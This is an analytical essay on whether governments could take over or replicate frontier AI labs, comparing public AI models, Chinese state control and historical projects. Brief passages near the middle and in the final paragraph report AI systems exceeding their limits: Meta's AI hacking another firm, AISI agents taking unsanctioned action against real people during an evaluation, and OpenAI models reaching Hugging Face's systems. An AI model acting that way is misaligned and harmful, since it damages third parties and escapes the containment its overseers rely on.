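Some of the loops are more fragile than others. A government could replace nervous investors, since lending and guaranteeing debts are among the things governments do best. The coding loop would survive as long as the lab kept its newest model and enough people to use it. The supply of data depends on customers, who tend to react more to a worse product than to politics, as Anthropic's growth after the designation suggests. The weak point is the staff. If most of them stayed and kept making an effort, a state owner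 could probably keep the other parts working for some time.

Meta's experience supports Hallard's claim that money can't quickly buy a frontier lab. In 2025 Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI group, which hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By Hallard's account, Meta still hadn't rejoined the top labs in early 2026. A new state lab would also have to catch up, but with lower pay, slower purchasing and citizenship rules.

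Meta is only one company, however, and its spending did produce some capability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report from August in which Meta admitted that its AI had hacked another firm, which a weak model is unlikely to manage. Other companies have caught up faster. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and a little over two years later its Grok 4 led several benchmarks. Researchers who move between labs take unwritten knowledge with them, which helps explain how Anthropic and xAI got started so quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski also discuss a leaked Google memo from 2023, which warned that the labs had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one lab from overtaking another.

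A government could therefore build a good lab from nothing if it could hire a strong team. With Musk's freedom and money, it might take two or three years. Four or five looks more realistic, because a government would also need time to pass a budget and get security clearances for staff. By then, private labs would be several model generations further on. The delay would matter less if the government wanted a reliable model for public services and didn't mind being a year behind.

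### What a state can do better

Hallard's argument leaves out some advantages a state has, the clearest of which is access to electricity. New power projects in the United States commonly wait several years to connect to the grid, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. The federal government can offer its own land, where local planning rules mostly don't apply, and the Energy Department has already chosen sites at four of its properties. The department can also order power stations to keep running in an emergency. If a shortage of electricity held back the labs more than a shortage of ideas, a government-backed lab could grow faster than a private one.

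But the government could do all of this for private labs without owning them. It can lease them land and speed up their permits without interfering in their research.

Secrecy is a stronger reason for direct control. A company has trouble defending itself against a foreign intelligence service because it can't tap that service's communications or investigate its own staff as thoroughly as a counterintelligence agency can. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military, concluded that a lab would probably need help from national-security agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

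Government agencies have had security failures too. In a breach made public in 2015, Chinese hackers took the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. A year later, somebody published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and criminals used one of them in attacks around the world. Strict secrecy also slows research, because people can't discuss a problem with colleagues who aren't cleared to know about it.

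A lab's unwritten knowledge is hard for a government to seize and also hard for a thief to steal. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the current model but not the ability to make the next one. The theft would still be serious if the model could hack into hospitals' computer systems.

A state can also try to keep researchers from leaving. Hallard notes that California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Congress could override that. Congress could go much further and treat frontier AI methods like information about designing nuclear weapons, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. A researcher could then resign but couldn't use those methods at another company. This would seriously weaken the staff's bargaining power, but it would also severely harm every private lab that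 relied on the same methods, and a foreign researcher could still go home.

### What pooling chips is worth

A national project could also put the chips of several labs to work on one model. Suppose four labs of equal size merge. The merged project has four times the computing that each had before. Any one of them would have reached the same amount by itself eventually, because labs keep adding chips. If a lab's computing multiplies by *g* every year, it quadruples in *t* years, where

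*g*^*t* = 4, so *t* = ln 4 / ln *g*

The merger increases computing by as much as *t* years of growth would. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The table uses both rates. It also includes a case in which the largest lab already had 40% of the combined computing, so a merger multiplies that lab's computing by 2.5 instead of four.

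| Yearly growth in computing | Four equal labs merge | The largest lab had 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 4.6-fold | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

A merger would provide only a one-time gain, because afterwards the project's computing would grow no faster than before and there would be no more large American labs to add. The gain would still be useful, since it would be about as large as the American lead over China or larger. But the merger would also harm competition.

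How long the advantage lasts depends on how much the merger slows research. Labs get more out of the same chips every year by finding better methods. Suppose a separate lab's methods improve threefold a year and the merged project's only twofold, while both add chips at the same rate. The project's fourfold advantage then shrinks by a third each year and disappears after

ln 4 / ln(3/2) ≈ 3.4 years

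If the merger stopped the project's methods from improving, the advantage would disappear in ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3 years. These rates of improvement are only examples, but they show that pooling can make up for a lot of bureaucracy over a short period. A government might accept that trade-off if it expected the decisive events within two years, but would be foolish to do so if it were planning for a decade.

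The project would get less than the full fourfold increase. Labs use chips from different makers, and software that runs well on Google's doesn't automatically run well on Nvidia's. The data centres are hundreds of miles apart, which makes them hard to use for a single training run. Many of the chips would still have to serve customers unless the government cut the customers off. Hallard thinks a lab could start using another company's existing data centre within weeks if it had the engineers to run it, while new chip orders take months or years.

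### When AI does more of the research

Hallard's case depends almost entirely on researchers being able to quit, but Hallard concedes that the labs are trying to reduce their need for researchers. Support and finance jobs disappear first, then ordinary programming jobs, and perhaps eventually research jobs. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to do this.

The automation of programming is well advanced. PitchBook reports that Claude handles more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and that each engineer ships eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose about 371% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though more of that rise came from demand for Claude than from automation.

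Eight times as much code doesn't mean research goes eight times as fast. Researchers also choose experiments, wait for chips and argue about results. If coding takes up a share *c* of the work on a new model and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*)

With *c* at 40% and *k* at eight, the result is about 1.5. The other 60% of the work now takes most of the time, and it still depends largely on people. On these assumptions, a lab in 2026 could lose many of its programmers without much harm, but losing the people who decide what to try would harm it seriously.

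The staff's power to resist a takeover will fall as AI takes over that part too. Suppose research output is proportional to *S*^*a*, where *S* is the number of researchers and *a* measures how much the work depends on them. If half of them resign, the output that remains is ½^*a*:

| Dependence on researchers (*a*) | Research that continues after half resign |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
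| 0.2 | 87% |

A mass resignation would ruin the lab at 0.9, but the government could tolerate it at 0.2. The formula treats all researchers as equal, which Hallard would dispute. The essay allows that the last 50 people in the building may have judgement no machine can copy, and so would keep enormous power, but also that the number of irreplaceable people may shrink faster than anyone expects.

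If most research were automated, control would move to the executives. Hallard contrasts a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives supervise mostly automated research. Governments have many ways to pressure 15 executives, and the American government has pressured defence contractors for decades. Automation may also put some of the unwritten knowledge on file, because an AI agent that runs an experiment usually leaves a record of what it tried and why. Officials could seize those records along with the weights.

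Automation might make it easier for researchers who leave to start a rival lab. Today they need dozens of colleagues. If AI agents could do those colleagues' work, five people with good judgement and access to chips might be enough. The government would then have to control the chips as well as the lab, which it is better placed to do.

If Hallard's forecast is right, a government would do best to wait until the labs have automated most of their research, when it could take control with little risk of researchers walking out. Hallard thinks this is perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run, but doubts that politicians will wait. A lab whose AI does most of the research would also improve its models faster, which would make officials more afraid of what it might build next. They would be most tempted to step in early, while the lab still depended on people who could leave.

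## The record of government-led AI models and technology projects

Several governments have funded their own AI models, but none has done so by seizing a private lab. Most of these projects never aimed at the frontier, so a public model may trail the best private one because its makers had different goals. South Korea set a more ambitious goal, so its programme is the most useful test of what public funding can achieve.

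### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it on 2 September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips.

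Swisscom (2025), the majority state-owned telephone company, says the funding consisted of more than 10 million hours of chip time, money from the universities' governing board and a contribution from Swisscom itself. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the chip time would have cost about $25 million. The electricity for training alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*.

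Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge. Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size released nine months earlier, scored 87.5%, and OpenAI reported about 93% for its April 2025 model, o3. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions where guessing gets 25%, Apertus scored 30.6% and Llama 3.3 scored 59.6%.

A shortage of computing power explains part of the gap. Training Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, took roughly 75 times as many. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about half as much computing as Apertus, and V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU.

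The Swiss team's choices also held the scores down. The team left out any website whose owner had asked AI companies not to collect its content, even where it had older copies of the pages. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English. The team hadn't yet used reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which improves a model's maths and programming. It also spent time adapting a scientific supercomputer to train the model. A faulty chip driver, system crashes and slow file storage made the training speed erratic until engineers fixed them.

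Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). It does some narrower jobs well. It translates Romansh, a small Swiss national language, better than Llama 3.3, and the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was already about two years behind the best American ones at launch. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can handle images, and the team trained the larger model on another two trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The Zurich software agency Liip found it more useful than the original but still hadn't used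 it for a client.

### Abu Dhabi's models

Abu Dhabi briefly came closer to the frontier. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Falcon scored about 70% on MMLU, the same as the model behind the original ChatGPT, which had come out ten months earlier. GPT-4, released that March, scored 86%.

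Falcon 180B was among the best open models of its day, but the institute then turned to smaller ones that run on cheap hardware. The largest model in its Falcon 3 family, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters.

In September 2025 a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They built it on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said it matched far larger models. It scored 81% on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American school maths competition, against about 95% for GPT-5. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that its training data contained questions from some of the other tests its makers had reported results for, which inflated those results.

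The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and Falcon can account for only a very small part of that. The country depends on American chips and has accepted limits on working with China to get them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, has also bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose models are much stronger than any Abu Dhabi has built.

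### South Korea's tournament

South Korea's science ministry wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. The programme dates to June 2025, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes how the ministry held a tournament for outside groups to build the model. Fifteen groups applied, and the government chose five. It rented chips from two of them for the other three to use, and gave all five training data. It also offered each team money to recruit researchers from abroad, but only one team took it. Officials planned to drop one team roughly every six months until two remained. The budget was about $350 million.

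By the end of 2025 SK Telecom, one of the five, had unveiled a model with 519 billion parameters, according to SK Telecom (2025). Size didn't bring the company the lead. In August 2026 the ministry compared the four teams then competing on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 37 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 |
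| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) | 31 |

The best American models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif 3 therefore reached about 75% of the top score, and would have needed around 60 points to reach 95%.

The ministry then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, an expert panel for 35 and user tests for 25. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) reports that only four points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, while five separated them in the user tests. Officials said Motif had lost narrowly, mainly on usability. Kan and his co-authors sharply criticise the evaluation because the user tests weren't blind, so a famous name could help, and because the experts graded vague qualities that favour big companies, such as "future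 plans".

A ten-point lead on this index is large, although the ministry was right that a benchmark can overstate how useful a model is. Motif asked to see the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). By October the other three teams were competing in the next round without Motif.

Officials had earlier disqualified Naver, the country's biggest search company, because its model used image and sound components from Qwen. A private lab would have used whichever parts worked best, but a rule against foreign components was reasonable for a project meant to reduce dependence on foreigners. However, the ministry made the rule clear only after the teams had submitted their models.

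The tournament did produce Motif 3, which Kan and colleagues rate as the best open model from outside China. Its developer, Motif, has fewer than 30 staff and had raised just $17 million. It spent about $15 million on computing for the model, including experiments. A modest subsidy and a capable private team were enough to produce a good open model, but not a frontier one.

In 2027 the South Korean government plans to start a separate and much larger project. It will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and companies must match the money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government's share is about 5% of what Anthropic has promised to spend in the year to September 2027. The new model is supposed to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is an easier target than the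 earlier one of competing with the best American models.

The table compares the public or publicly funded models with a leading private model from the same period. The MMLU scores come from different testers who asked the questions in different ways, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Model | Released | Test | Score | Private model | Did it aim at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
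| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | MMLU | about 70% | GPT-4: 86% | Among open models |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | MMLU | 69.6% | o3: about 93% | No |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | AIME 2025 | 81% | GPT-5: about 95% | In reasoning only |
| Motif 3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 47 | Claude Opus: 63 | Yes |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the US government's main AI programme, by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments in one platform, and to train specialised models for problems such as fusion power and new materials. The programme doesn't try to compete with ChatGPT, and the order set no target on any general AI benchmark. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to show the platform working on at least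 one problem.

The order provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investment in the programme, about what Anthropic pays to lease the Colossus data centre for eight days. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a government physicist who needs a general-purpose model will probably use a private one. The programme's stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Whether it succeeds will be little evidence of whether the department could build a model like Claude.

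### China directs its labs but lets companies build the models

Chinese models are the closest to the American frontier. The Chinese government has far more power over its labs than the US government has over American ones, but private companies still design the models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent.

The Chinese state owns small stakes in some of the country's technology companies. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. State bodies later took similar stakes, known as golden shares, in Alibaba subsidiaries, mainly to influence what appears on news and video apps. Funds owned by city governments also invested in the AI company Zhipu in 2025.

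**Approval before release.** Under rules from August 2023, a company must register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public in mainland China. To prepare under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. The model must also answer nearly all the questions on another list, so that a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

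Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August. Some of that wait was ordinary testing, but the timing suggests that Baidu was also waiting for government approval. It launched within weeks of China's generative AI rules taking effect, along with several competitors that had also just received approval. The rules don't cover models offered only abroad, which helps explain how Chinese labs can publish open weights for foreign developers so quickly.

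China's rules also change what its models say. In September 2025, the US testing centre CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did (CAISI, 2025).

DeepSeek is the clearest case of government pressure delaying a model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next major model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers working in DeepSeek's office, so the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. It missed a planned launch in May 2025 and didn't release its next major model, V4, until April 2026, though it released smaller updates in between. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources, and problems with Huawei's chips may not explain the whole delay.

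In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Neither report linked these restrictions to a delay in releasing a model. The restrictions might do more harm over time by making it harder to learn from foreign colleagues and to recruit people who want to travel.

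Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier partly because following is cheaper than leading. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months. If the leader used an amount *C*, a lab that matches it *m* months later needs

*C* × 2^(−*m*/8)

Chinese labs are, on average, seven months behind the leader. A lab that far behind needs only about 55% of the leader's computing. It also knows which ideas worked, so it wastes less on failed experiments.

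Chinese engineers have also been good at reducing the computing power their models need. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) explains how DeepSeek did this with V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low precision. The widely cited cost of under $6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research. DeepSeek also had thousands of Nvidia chips, and it competed with a dozen other Chinese labs for staff and attention.

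Grogan goes further, arguing that open models had already reached frontier performance by early 2026. British and American tests of Kimi K3 that July count against this, at least for hacking, where Kimi was far behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on a rival model's answers would learn little about hacking if the rival refuses hacking questions.

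China's government decides who may launch a chatbot and pressures companies over chips, but it lets them choose their research and compete for customers. China therefore provides evidence about partial control rather than a state takeover. When officials did influence a central technical decision at DeepSeek, the model came out late.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who favour a national AI project often point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, which were both achieved quickly. The US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, spent about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and NASA reached it in July 1969. Apollo cost about $26 billion before adjusting for inflation.

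| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | A working bomb | A person on the Moon and safely back | None, since each model is out of date within months |
| Customer | The US military | The US government | More than a billion people and many companies |
| Private rivals at the start | None | None | Several, all ahead of the government |
| Product sold to the public | None | None | Chatbots, programming tools and business services |

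The Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied on private companies. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium, and Grumman built the lunar lander. But the government defined the job and was the only buyer, so nobody had to set a price, win customers or respond to a competitor's product. When Congress lost interest in the Moon, there was no other buyer to pay for more landings, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

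These examples make a stronger case for national AI projects with a clear goal and a single customer, such as a programme to find and repair every serious flaw in the government's own software, than for a programme to run ChatGPT, which would have neither.

The usual examples also make government projects look better than their full record, because people remember the successes. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year effort to build machines for artificial intelligence. The project spent about 54 billion yen, then roughly $400 million, and produced working parallel computers. But the ministry had committed to special hardware for logical reasoning, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that by 1992 few companies wanted it. Japan's project resembles frontier AI more closely than Apollo does, because private firms were already selling competing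 machines and officials kept to their plan as the technology changed.

### The Human Genome Project against Celera

Public and private teams competed to read the human genome, the full sequence of human DNA. The public Human Genome Project, led by the United States with Britain and other countries, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company that promised to sequence the genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the public project.

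The public scientists cut the genome into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged and then read them one by one. Celera instead broke the whole genome into millions of small fragments, read them all and used computers to put them together. This method was faster, but harder to get right where the DNA repeats itself.

Competition from Celera sped up the public Human Genome Project. Within a year, the project's leaders had moved their target date for a rough draft from 2001 to spring 2000, and they concentrated the work in a few large centres. The two teams announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project published an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan.

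The costs are not directly comparable because the public money also paid for maps, better technology and the genomes of other species. The public team posted its data online every day, so Celera could download it and combine it with its own. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's method would not have worked without that data, and Celera disputed this. Both teams also bought their fastest sequencing machines from Celera's parent company.

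The public genome data were free, while Celera charged for access and restricted what companies could do with its sequences. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had held for up to two years with genes that had been public all along. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30%.

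The government-led Human Genome Project kept up with Celera, a fast private rival, and gave the public more useful results. But it had two advantages that a state AI lab would lack. The genome stayed the same while scientists read it, so a careful team that finished later could still produce something better. The project was also ahead when Celera arrived, with eight years of work done, whereas a new state AI lab would start behind. The nearest AI equivalent of the project's free data is an open-weight model, which other companies can build on without asking permission.

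### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket partly to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and it first flew in 2010. NASA then used its own cost model, which draws on the cost of past space projects, to estimate what the same rocket would have cost the agency:

| Approach | Development cost | Multiple of SpaceX's cost |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's traditional approach | $4.0 billion | 10 |
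| NASA, with more commercial methods | $1.7 billion | 4.4 |
| SpaceX's actual spending | $390 million | 1 |

SpaceX's figure, which NASA checked, includes $90 million for an earlier rocket, Falcon 1. The other two estimates are predictions about a rocket that NASA never built, and they differ widely because they make different assumptions about management. SpaceX made most parts itself and kept its staff small. A traditional NASA contract pays a company's costs plus a fee, so the contractor has less reason to keep costs down.

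In 2010 Congress ordered NASA to build a large rocket, the Space Launch System, and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022, nearly six years late.

NASA paid SpaceX $396 million to help develop Falcon 9 and its cargo capsule, promised it delivery contracts and shared decades of engineering knowledge. It paid in fixed amounts as SpaceX reached agreed milestones. NASA had also chosen Rocketplane Kistler, which couldn't raise enough private money, and ended that agreement in 2007 after spending about $32 million. Paying by milestone limited what a failure cost taxpayers, but NASA needed more than one company willing to take part.

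Falcon 9 is a better argument for a government buying AI from private labs than for owning one. A government that wanted a model for hospitals could publish the tests it must pass and pay several labs as their models pass them. The comparison is weaker on total cost, because chips make up a large part of a frontier lab's spending and a government would pay Nvidia about the same price as anyone else. Better management therefore could not cut the bill by nine-tenths.

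### Testing other people's models

Government teams have done well at evaluating models. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) only a week after the model launched. The results were somewhat useful to everyone who had to judge the risk from an open model with hacking skills.

The tests used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into completely. Kimi did so in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Kimi also scored 32% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 24% for the previous best open model.

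The institutes disclosed several limits of their tests. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. They could run only some of the tests on Moonshot's model because of its hosting arrangements. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help with hacking from those models than the scores indicate.

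This work shows that governments can recruit skilled AI specialists and let them publish quickly. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries have shown interest in Britain's institute since it tested Claude Mythos in April. The institute has offered technical staff salaries well above normal civil-service pay, though far below what the labs offer.

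Testing is a much smaller job than building, however. Each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. Even if a model charged Fable 5's price of $50 per million for every one of them, ten attempts would cost

10 × 100 × $50 = $50,000

A frontier training programme costs thousands of times as much. The testers also start with a finished model and didn't have to invent every test, since the browser test came from Carnegie Mellon University. They don't have to keep customers or defend a market against rivals.

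Government testers also have accidents like those at the labs. AISI, the British institute, has disclosed that its AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when its models reached Hugging Face's systems. Keeping a capable model inside a test is difficult for any organisation, and a state lab would have to do it every day.
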